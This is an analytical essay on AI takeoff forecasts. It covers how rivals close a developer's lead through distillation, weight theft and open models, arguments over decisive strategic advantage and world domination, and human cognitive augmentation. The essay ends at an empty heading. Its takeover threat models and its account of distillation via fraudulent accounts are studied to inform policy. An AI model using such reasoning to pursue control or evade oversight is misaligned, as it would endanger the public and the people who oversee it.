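In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, so they favour tidy problems over ordinary work. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and he finds that the gap is widening.

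If real research depends on abilities that benchmarks miss, the feedback loop could be much weaker than benchmark trends suggest. But Naam's comparison with OpenAI covers only about four months, and he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less. AI also improved rapidly on the freelance projects Christiano cited, which resemble ordinary work more than most benchmarks do. Neither set of results shows how well AI would choose which research to pursue.

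Other observers accept that AI helps researchers but see nothing exceptional in it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a view in which AI tools resemble modern programming languages or digital spreadsheets, which made people more productive without setting off an explosion. The comparison suits AI used as an assistant, which METR found was its main role at Anthropic, but it fits less well as AI takes over whole projects.

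Many AI researchers have expected a much longer wait. In the combined forecast from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the chance of human-level machines reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047. The chance of every occupation being automated reached 10 per cent only in 2037.

The 2047 date is two decades later than the AI Futures Project's date for AI that can take over AI research, but the survey is older and the milestones differ. An AI that can automate AI research might still fail to match a good lawyer or therapist. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 could expect either two decades of steady improvement or a long plateau followed by a sudden breakthrough.

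### Track records

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected to wait 22 years for AI that could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years for AI that could solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, less than three years later, OpenAI published a claimed advance on the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The researchers also expected to wait 19 years for AI that could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. By March 2026, an automated system had produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than main conferences.

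Specialists who followed the field closely made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2, and the lowest figure it would not have found surprising was 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had reportedly put the chance of an acceleration like the one that occurred at only about 4 per cent.

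Other forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* judges the prediction clearly wrong. The same month, Anthropic forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why that was unlikely. The forecast period had begun by November 2026, but AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers.

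The AI Futures Project has revised its estimates in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November revision again moved towards earlier dates. Frequent updates are reasonable when evidence changes quickly, but they show how far one year's data can move a forecast.

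A forecaster who has just underestimated progress should usually expect more of it than before, but how much more depends on what caused the surprise. If the cause was a lasting feedback loop, the next estimate may still be too low. If it was a one-time gain, extending the new trend would overestimate later progress. *METR Time Horizons* gave a reason to expect an overestimate, predicting that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning's share of computing budgets could no longer rise so quickly. The ECI showed no slowdown by September 2026, but most of that two-year period was still to come.

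The November forecasts are also not independent of one another, because Cotra's calculation and the AI Futures Project's revision both rely heavily on METR's report, and Christiano cited it too. If METR misjudged the redacted evidence, all of the forecasts would be wrong in the same direction.

### How much weight a minority view needs

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human survival, and found that 82 per cent of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The speakers differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, such as how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from failures, and rarely over present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample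 of experts, and this debate is broader than the one about sudden jumps. But if the same pattern holds for sudden jumps, present data alone will not resolve the disagreement.

Someone who has to plan before the dispute is settled can't just adopt the more reassuring view. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A planner who gives his judgement a weight of only 10 per cent, and otherwise assumes the chance is zero, still arrives at about 3 per cent. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would avert is worth taking if the chance is above 0.1 per cent. The planner would have to reduce the weight on Christiano's judgement to 0.3 per cent to get an estimate that low.

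The same arithmetic would make almost any alarming opinion hard to dismiss, so the weight we give an opinion has to depend on the person's reasons and record. Christiano spent years arguing against sudden jumps, and he changed his estimate after seeing evidence that also surprised METR's staff. Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that benchmark gains will carry over to open-ended research, and they may be right. Those doubts can justify a probability well below one in three, but 0.1 per cent would require evidence that the feedback loop almost certainly fails, and four months of data on how companies use AI can't establish that.

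## How rival developers could close a lead

The harm a sudden jump in AI capability could do depends partly on how long the developer that makes it stays ahead. If rivals catch up within weeks, the developer has little time to use its advantage against them, but if they need years, it might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Evidence about how quickly rivals could catch up therefore affects how high a probability of a jump planners can safely ignore, though it doesn't change the probability itself.

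### Months and points

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months later. If the leader gains 15 points a year on a capability index, the rival trails by 3.75 points. If the leader gains 60 points a year, the same delay leaves the rival 15 points behind, a gap four times as large.

That example assumes that the rival speeds up too, after its usual delay. Other outcomes are possible. The table starts from the 3.75-point lead and shows the position one year after the leader's pace rises from 15 to 60 points a year:

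| Rival's pace | Lead in points | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 60 three months after the leader's | 15 | 3 months |
| Rises to 60 on the same day as the leader's | 3.75 | about 3 weeks |
| Stays at 15 | 48.75 | nearly 10 months |

A leader that kept an AI research feedback loop to itself could produce the outcome in the bottom row.

The lead in time here means how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level, which is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. The two differ most after a jump. If a leader that is three months and 3.75 points ahead suddenly gains 20 more points, the backward-looking gap is still three months the next day, but a rival gaining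 15 points a year would need 19 months to reach the leader's new level.

Most published estimates of delay are backward-looking, so they can make a rival seem closer than it is. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that it matched a model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

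### Copying ideas

Rivals may make the same discovery independently, especially if they were already close, though this could take weeks or years. Secrecy can't prevent it, but a shortage of skilled people or of chips for experiments can. Even without details, news of a breakthrough can also help by persuading rivals that the effort is worthwhile, an effect that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares to the first four-minute mile.

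When a developer publishes a method, rivals still have to make it work and train a model, and the training run alone might take three months. Incomplete information is sometimes enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A leader can slow rivals down by publishing nothing, as long as its products don't reveal too much.

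Staff who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. They can pass it on within weeks, but high pay and strict limits on who knows what reduce how much knowledge spreads this way. Staff also move from rivals to the leader. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

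None of these routes supplies computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage, partly because leaders copy from followers too. It doesn't rule out that possibility if there are more breakthroughs as large as reasoning models. But a method whose benefit grows with scale would give the largest gain to the developer with the most chips, even if everyone knew about it.

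### Copying a model's answers

A rival can also learn from a released model without knowing how it works. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

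Distillation can be quick, because a follower may need only a fairly small set of answers, but it copies some abilities much better than others. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 84 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 97 per cent for R1, and 29 per cent on a harder set, against 80 per cent for R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a follower's computing needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Developers still have to do much of the reinforcement learning themselves. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which describes a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

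Leaders can restrict access or look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the effect may not last. Distillers had been collecting about 36 million messages a month, so between 360,000 and 3.6 million a month would remain. DeepSeek needed 800,000 examples to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. If one message is worth about as much as one example, distillers could still collect that many in roughly one to ten weeks. Matching a frontier model in all areas would take far more examples.

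Rivals cannot distill a model (train their own on its outputs) if the leading developer never releases it. This matters for sudden jumps because the most capable system may exist for months inside one company before any customer can use it.

### Obtaining the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the whole capability without training anything. Breaking in might take months, but copying the files could take hours. Good security can prevent the theft, and a shortage of chips can limit how many copies the thief runs. The thief also starts to fall behind again as the leader improves. If the leader gains 60 points a year, the gap is 15 points after three months, unless the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research.

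The leader may also share its model willingly. A licence can give a partner access within a day, but the leader can usually withdraw it, and a government could forbid it. Publishing the weights gives everyone a permanent copy, which closes the lead more completely than any other route but also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards.

### How long catching up has taken

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the easiest followers to observe. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. At the usual pace of 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months.

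Part of the difference arises because records rise in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5, then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. Counting back to the first better model gives a delay of five months, but the true delay could be anywhere between five and eight.

The largest American companies are much closer to one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models within two weeks of each other in February 2026, and the three models scored between 155.3 and 156.6, a difference of about one month of progress. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

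Rival developers may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old.

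Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In May 2026, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs, matching Mythos Preview's result a month earlier. OpenAI could hardly have copied the ability and trained a new model in a month, so it had probably been on course to reach it independently. The match is approximate, because 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

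AISI warned that its estimate for open models didn't predict whether they would repeat these jumps. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

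Reasoning models show how quickly others can reproduce a new method. DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1.

However, the delay was 14 months if counted from OpenAI's reported prototype of November 2023, and outsiders had little to copy for most of that time. A company that jumped ahead and kept quiet about it could therefore hold its lead for much longer than the usual four to seven months.

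### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The Soviet Union still needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. A shortage of advanced chips could similarly delay an AI developer that already knew how to build a rival's system.

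The United States also misjudged its lead. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A developer today could make the same mistake about a rival that releases nothing.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways. A strong AI system can help to build its successor, whereas a bomb does not help its owner to design better bombs, so a four-year lead in AI could bring a far greater advantage than the same lead in nuclear weapons. A thief with enough chips could also use a stolen model within days, while a country that stole documents about the bomb would still need a reactor. The Soviet Union gained some protection from its first few bombs even though the United States had well over a hundred, but nobody knows whether an AI system several months behind the best would offer similar protection. Finally, the bombing of Hiroshima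 showed the world that the United States was ahead, whereas a laboratory might keep a jump in AI capability secret.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world, and it is doubtful that it could have. Bostrom called a lead large enough to do so a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). The owner has this advantage even if it decides not to use it.

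In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could give a leader such an advantage:

1. In the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of all others in technology could probably have conquered them.
2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough.
3. Technology projects already have leads of that length fairly often.
4. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret could hold on to such a lead for several years.

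One reader doubted Kokotajlo's suggestion that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. The reader argued that the German army would have collapsed in 1910 without the trade and supplies it depended on.

Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. He didn't think a company could do it, because a company needs chips, energy and other firms' inventions, and would soon fall behind if it refused to trade its own technology for them. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example through lobbying backed by advanced AI.

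Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, saying he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance but stay three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks as everyone speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead while the world speeds up tenfold is then almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that his argument was wrong, but he still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the important research could probably gain a decisive advantage.

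His correction depends on most progress being public. Anthropic treats the details of its recent acceleration as commercial secrets, so rivals benefit much less than in the example. The correction weakens as more research moves inside companies and AI systems do more of it there.

Nuclear deterrence is a further obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage. In an interview with Rodriguez, two guests argued that even an AI-assisted first strike that was 95 per cent effective would be an enormous gamble, since it would leave 50 of 1,000 warheads intact. No country can rehearse such a strike against the real target, so it could hardly be certain of success. The guests thought a cyberattack on the networks linking leaders to their weapons might be the most plausible way round deterrence. A decisive advantage would require more than better AI, but it isn't clear how much more.

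### When the leader slows down

A lead also closes if the leader slows down and its rivals don't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the ECI's usual pace, a complete two-week halt would mean about 0.6 points less progress. That is a small part of a four-month lead over open models, but half of a one-month lead over another large company.

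Delaying a release could lengthen a lead if the leader continues its research while the model stays private. The leader loses revenue, but its rivals cannot distil the model. Reuters reported in September, for example, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

Followers may slow down along with the leader. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. For example, a rival 8 points behind a leader that stopped completely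 would catch up in about six months if it gained 15 points a year. If a third of that progress depended on the leader's new models, it would need nearly ten months.

The leader has strong reasons not to pause, because pausing costs money and might let a less careful rival overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that policy, a pause becomes less likely as rivals get closer, even if the risk stays the same.

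Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, the leader can always find a reason to put off slowing down. The American lead may already be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter limits on renting chips and better defences against distillation might leave Chinese models nine months behind, up from three to six months in September.

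Governments could instead impose a slowdown. A law in one country would bind only its own developers, so foreign rivals could keep closing the gap. *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and others that he discussed with Lawfare, proposes that the United States and China become highly transparent about their AI research to avoid a race and delay superintelligence. If neither side could hide a large project, each could slow down with less fear that the other was secretly continuing.

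## How human augmentation could close a lead

A sudden jump could also put AI systems far ahead of people, including the people who own them. Rival developers can't close that lead, because catching up would only add more AI systems that outperform people. Some researchers propose closing it through augmentation, which means raising human cognitive ability by biological, neural or computational means. Some of these methods would take a human generation to have any effect. Others could work in adults, but most of their successes so far have restored abilities that patients had lost.

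### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. If parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = i × a × s

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the best of a group is above the group's average. For the best of ten, i is 1.54. The accuracy, a, is the correlation between the score and the embryos' true genetic potential, and s is the standard deviation of that potential among siblings.

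The best-known estimate comes from *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). According to the essay *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they took s to be 7.5 IQ points and found that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points on average. Since 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5, their calculation must assume an accuracy of 1. The estimate is therefore the gain from a perfect predictor, which nobody has.

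Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that researchers could actually build. It explained 4.3 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. If inherited variants account for half of all differences in IQ, which is consistent with a sibling spread of 7.5 points, the score captures 8.6 per cent of the genetic part. Its accuracy is the square root of that, 0.29. Companies that sell embryo tests have since claimed much better scores, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.63. The formula then gives these gains in IQ points:

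| Embryos | Selection intensity | Accuracy 0.29 | Accuracy 0.63 | Perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from real genomes and found that selecting among five, the typical number in an IVF cycle, would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Selecting among ten would gain about 3 points, and selecting among a hundred would gain only 1.6 times as much as selecting among ten.

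Researchers disagree about how accurate the scores can become. A sceptical geneticist's essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points at most, because comparisons between siblings attribute only 14 per cent of the differences in IQ to the variants that such scores use. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the limit at 9. Higher estimates often include a correction for the unreliability of short IQ tests, which hides part of the genetic effect. The companies' claims also depend on such a correction, and outsiders can't check a score if the method behind it is a trade secret.

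Real patients would gain less than the formula implies, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the scores available in 2016, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of IVF patients. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, using a much better score to choose among ten embryos raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, but the child still has about a one in four chance of being below average.

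A small rise in average IQ can multiply the number of people with very high IQs. About 0.13 per cent of people have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 7 points and the spread stayed the same, the share would rise to about 0.57 per cent, or about four times as many people. That would take near-universal use of IVF, and according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, it is doubtful that even 10 per cent of Americans would ever use IVF to select for intelligence.

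The children would also have to grow up, and the first baby from this kind of screening, born in 2020, won't turn 20 until 2040. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

### Many generations in a laboratory

Larger gains would require selection over several generations, which could in principle all take place before anyone is born. In iterated embryo selection, technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less. Ten rounds would then take five years or less, and would add 34 points if each round added 3.4.

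That total is probably too high for a score with an accuracy of 0.29, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on, and the score becomes less reliable as the embryos' DNA diverges from that of the people in the original studies. A more accurate score could raise the total considerably. Nobody knows how being several standard deviations beyond the present human range would affect a person's mind or health, since no such people exist to study.

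The main obstacle is converting human stem cells into healthy eggs and sperm. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but iterated selection would need the human process to work reliably through many rounds. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, whose estimates date from 2016 and 2017, put the method more than ten years away and its cost at $1 million to $100 million. Inbreeding is another problem, so a programme would have to start with many donors or use part of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. The children might also have little genetic connection to the parents who raised them.

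### Editing embryos and adults

Gene editing would change variants directly, without waiting for a good combination to arise by chance. *Embryo Editing*, a companion analysis, notes that a clinic could limit its editing to the embryo it planned to implant. If that embryo failed, the clinic could make the same changes to the next one, whereas a clinic that relied on selection would have to use its second-best embryo.

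But each edit would add very little. A polygenic score can use any variant that tends to accompany higher ability, but an edit works only if the variant itself causes the difference. Suppose a causal edit adds 0.2 IQ points and a third of the chosen variants are causal. A hundred edits would then add about 7 points, and each would risk damage elsewhere in the genome. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, expect editing at many sites in human embryos to become feasible within the next three decades. They focus on disease, and calculate that a few edits could greatly reduce some risks. Once the technology was ready, children edited for intelligence would still need two decades to grow up.

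Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid that second delay. The LessWrong essay *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023) proposes using viruses or fatty particles to carry editing molecules into the brain, where they would change hundreds of variants in a large share of the cells. Nobody has raised a person's intelligence this way. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed for one mutation in his liver, an organ that fatty particles reach easily. The brain is much harder to reach, and repeated doses could provoke the immune system. Many of the relevant variants may also act while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would be too late.

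### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records the activity of nerve cells and translates it into commands for a machine. The most impressive human trials have restored speech to people with paralysis. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. As she tried to speak, software decoded 62 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation, and got about a quarter of them wrong. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute.

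Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had twelve users by September 2025. Its first user controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second (one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice), which is close to what people manage without an implant. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people convey only about 10 bits a second in many activities, from typing to playing video games, although their senses take in about a billion.

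Given these figures, restoring communication is very different from improving thought. The patient in a speech trial has already composed the sentence, and the implant does the work of the muscles. A healthy person with the same implant would still compose sentences at the usual speed. Even a connection a thousand times as fast would help little if the brain could neither produce nor absorb information at that rate.

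An implant would have to improve memory, attention or reasoning itself to count as augmentation in the full sense. The closest result comes from Hampson and colleagues (2018), who worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, which is essential to memory, while the patients performed a memory task. They then stimulated it in patterns based on each patient's own successful trials, which improved short-term memory by about 35 per cent. Many people with epilepsy have impaired memories, so the result may not carry over to healthy people. Nobody has shown a comparable gain in reasoning, and nobody knows how large the gains from implants could be. A working implant could help adults as soon as surgeons could fit it, but trials of brain surgery on healthy people would take years.

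### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain in software. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the task into recording what brain cells do, mapping how they connect, and building a working simulation from both. Mapping has advanced furthest. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025, the MICrONS project mapped more than 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there.

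A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. When researchers imaged one cubic millimetre of human cortex, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, a whole brain would need about 1.7 million petabytes.

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how experience changes it. Scientists have had a nearly complete map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still have no simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Researchers used a simplified model of the fly's brain to correctly predict which neurons are involved in feeding and grooming, which is useful progress but far short of emulating a fly. No trend supports a firm date for emulating a human brain.

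If a brain emulation ever worked, its potential would be very great, because its owner could run it faster on better hardware or make thousands of copies of a gifted scientist. Even so, this might not close AI's lead over people. The scan would probably destroy the original brain, and everyone who had not been scanned would be as far behind as before. An emulation with a person's memories and values might reasonably count as an augmented human, but it would be software that others could copy, alter or switch off, and it would compete with AI for the same chips. Brain research could even widen the lead. If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core, a partial understanding of the brain might be enough to build a powerful AI long before anyone could copy a person.

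### Working with AI

People can use AI tools without having surgery or waiting for a new generation to grow up, and hundreds of millions already do. Testing people without the tool shows whether it has raised their own ability. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm to exam results, but didn't clearly improve them.

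People can learn from AI over longer periods. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016, when professionals began to study with strong programs. The players themselves became better at Go, but they remain much weaker than the programs.

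Most workers care less about their unaided ability than about what they can do with AI, but AI alone may do better still. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to improve results where the person was better than the AI and to worsen them where the AI was better, mainly because people didn't know when to overrule it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

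Teams in these experiments did better at creating something than at choosing between options, so people may keep a useful role longer in open-ended work. METR's finding that AI was still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers in autumn 2026 fits this. But the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed date from 2020 to 2023. With each new generation of models, AI outperforms people at more tasks, and on those tasks human involvement lowers the quality of the result.

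Users can also badly misjudge how much they gain from AI, which is a reason for caution about reports such as the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

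AI assistance is the fastest form of augmentation, but its benefits depend on people still having something to add. A manager who approves an AI's plans without understanding them is using the AI's ability but hasn't caught up with the AI.

### Human generations and AI development cycles

If a programme of embryo selection began today and its first children became researchers at 25, they would start work in the early 2050s. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows development. If an intelligence explosion then made progress ten times as fast, the 25 years in which the children grew up would contain about 250 years of progress at the old rate. A gain of 7 IQ points, or even 34, would not visibly narrow a gap that large.

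AI could shorten some of the delay. It might find causal variants, design safer editors or decode brain signals more accurately, and methods that work in adults would benefit most. It could do much less to speed up clinical trials, and it has no obvious way to shorten childhood. This help may also come too late to close a lead, because an AI able to solve the hardest problems in neuroscience would probably be far ahead of people already. Its developers could apply the same ability to AI research, where experiments take hours or weeks.

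Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The paper gives AI an ability that grows exponentially,

Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0) · e^(kt)

and gives the natural brain a fixed capacity, Φ_H. Once AI passes Φ_H, people add capacity with brain–machine interfaces or with brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Kitamura argues that interfaces eventually reach a limit, because a person can't genuinely consent to decisions that pass through a machine faster than the brain can follow. After that point, only organoids, or organoids combined with interfaces, keep up with AI. The combination needs less added tissue for the same capacity, so Kitamura considers it less of a threat to the user's sense of identity.

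Kitamura's conclusion that people can keep up follows almost directly from the assumptions. Kitamura assumes that organoids can add any amount of capacity, with sufficiently advanced engineering, and that this capacity simply adds to the brain's. If AI's ability doubled every year after reaching the human level, a person would need the equivalent of 1,023 extra brains after ten years. Today's organoids are a few millimetres across, and nobody has shown that one can improve human thinking. Kitamura also limits interfaces by how much a person can authentically decide, but measures AI by how much it can process.

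Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast augmentation technology develops, but closing a lead depends on that speed. With the same yearly doubling, an augmentation that arrived 20 years after AI reached the human level would face AI about a million times as capable as that level. Starting organoid research earlier would reduce the delay, but the model can't show whether it could start early enough. The paper's argument about consent, that people control only as much of a decision as they can understand, is more useful because it also applies to AI assistance, however powerful the machine.

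### A halt to let people catch up

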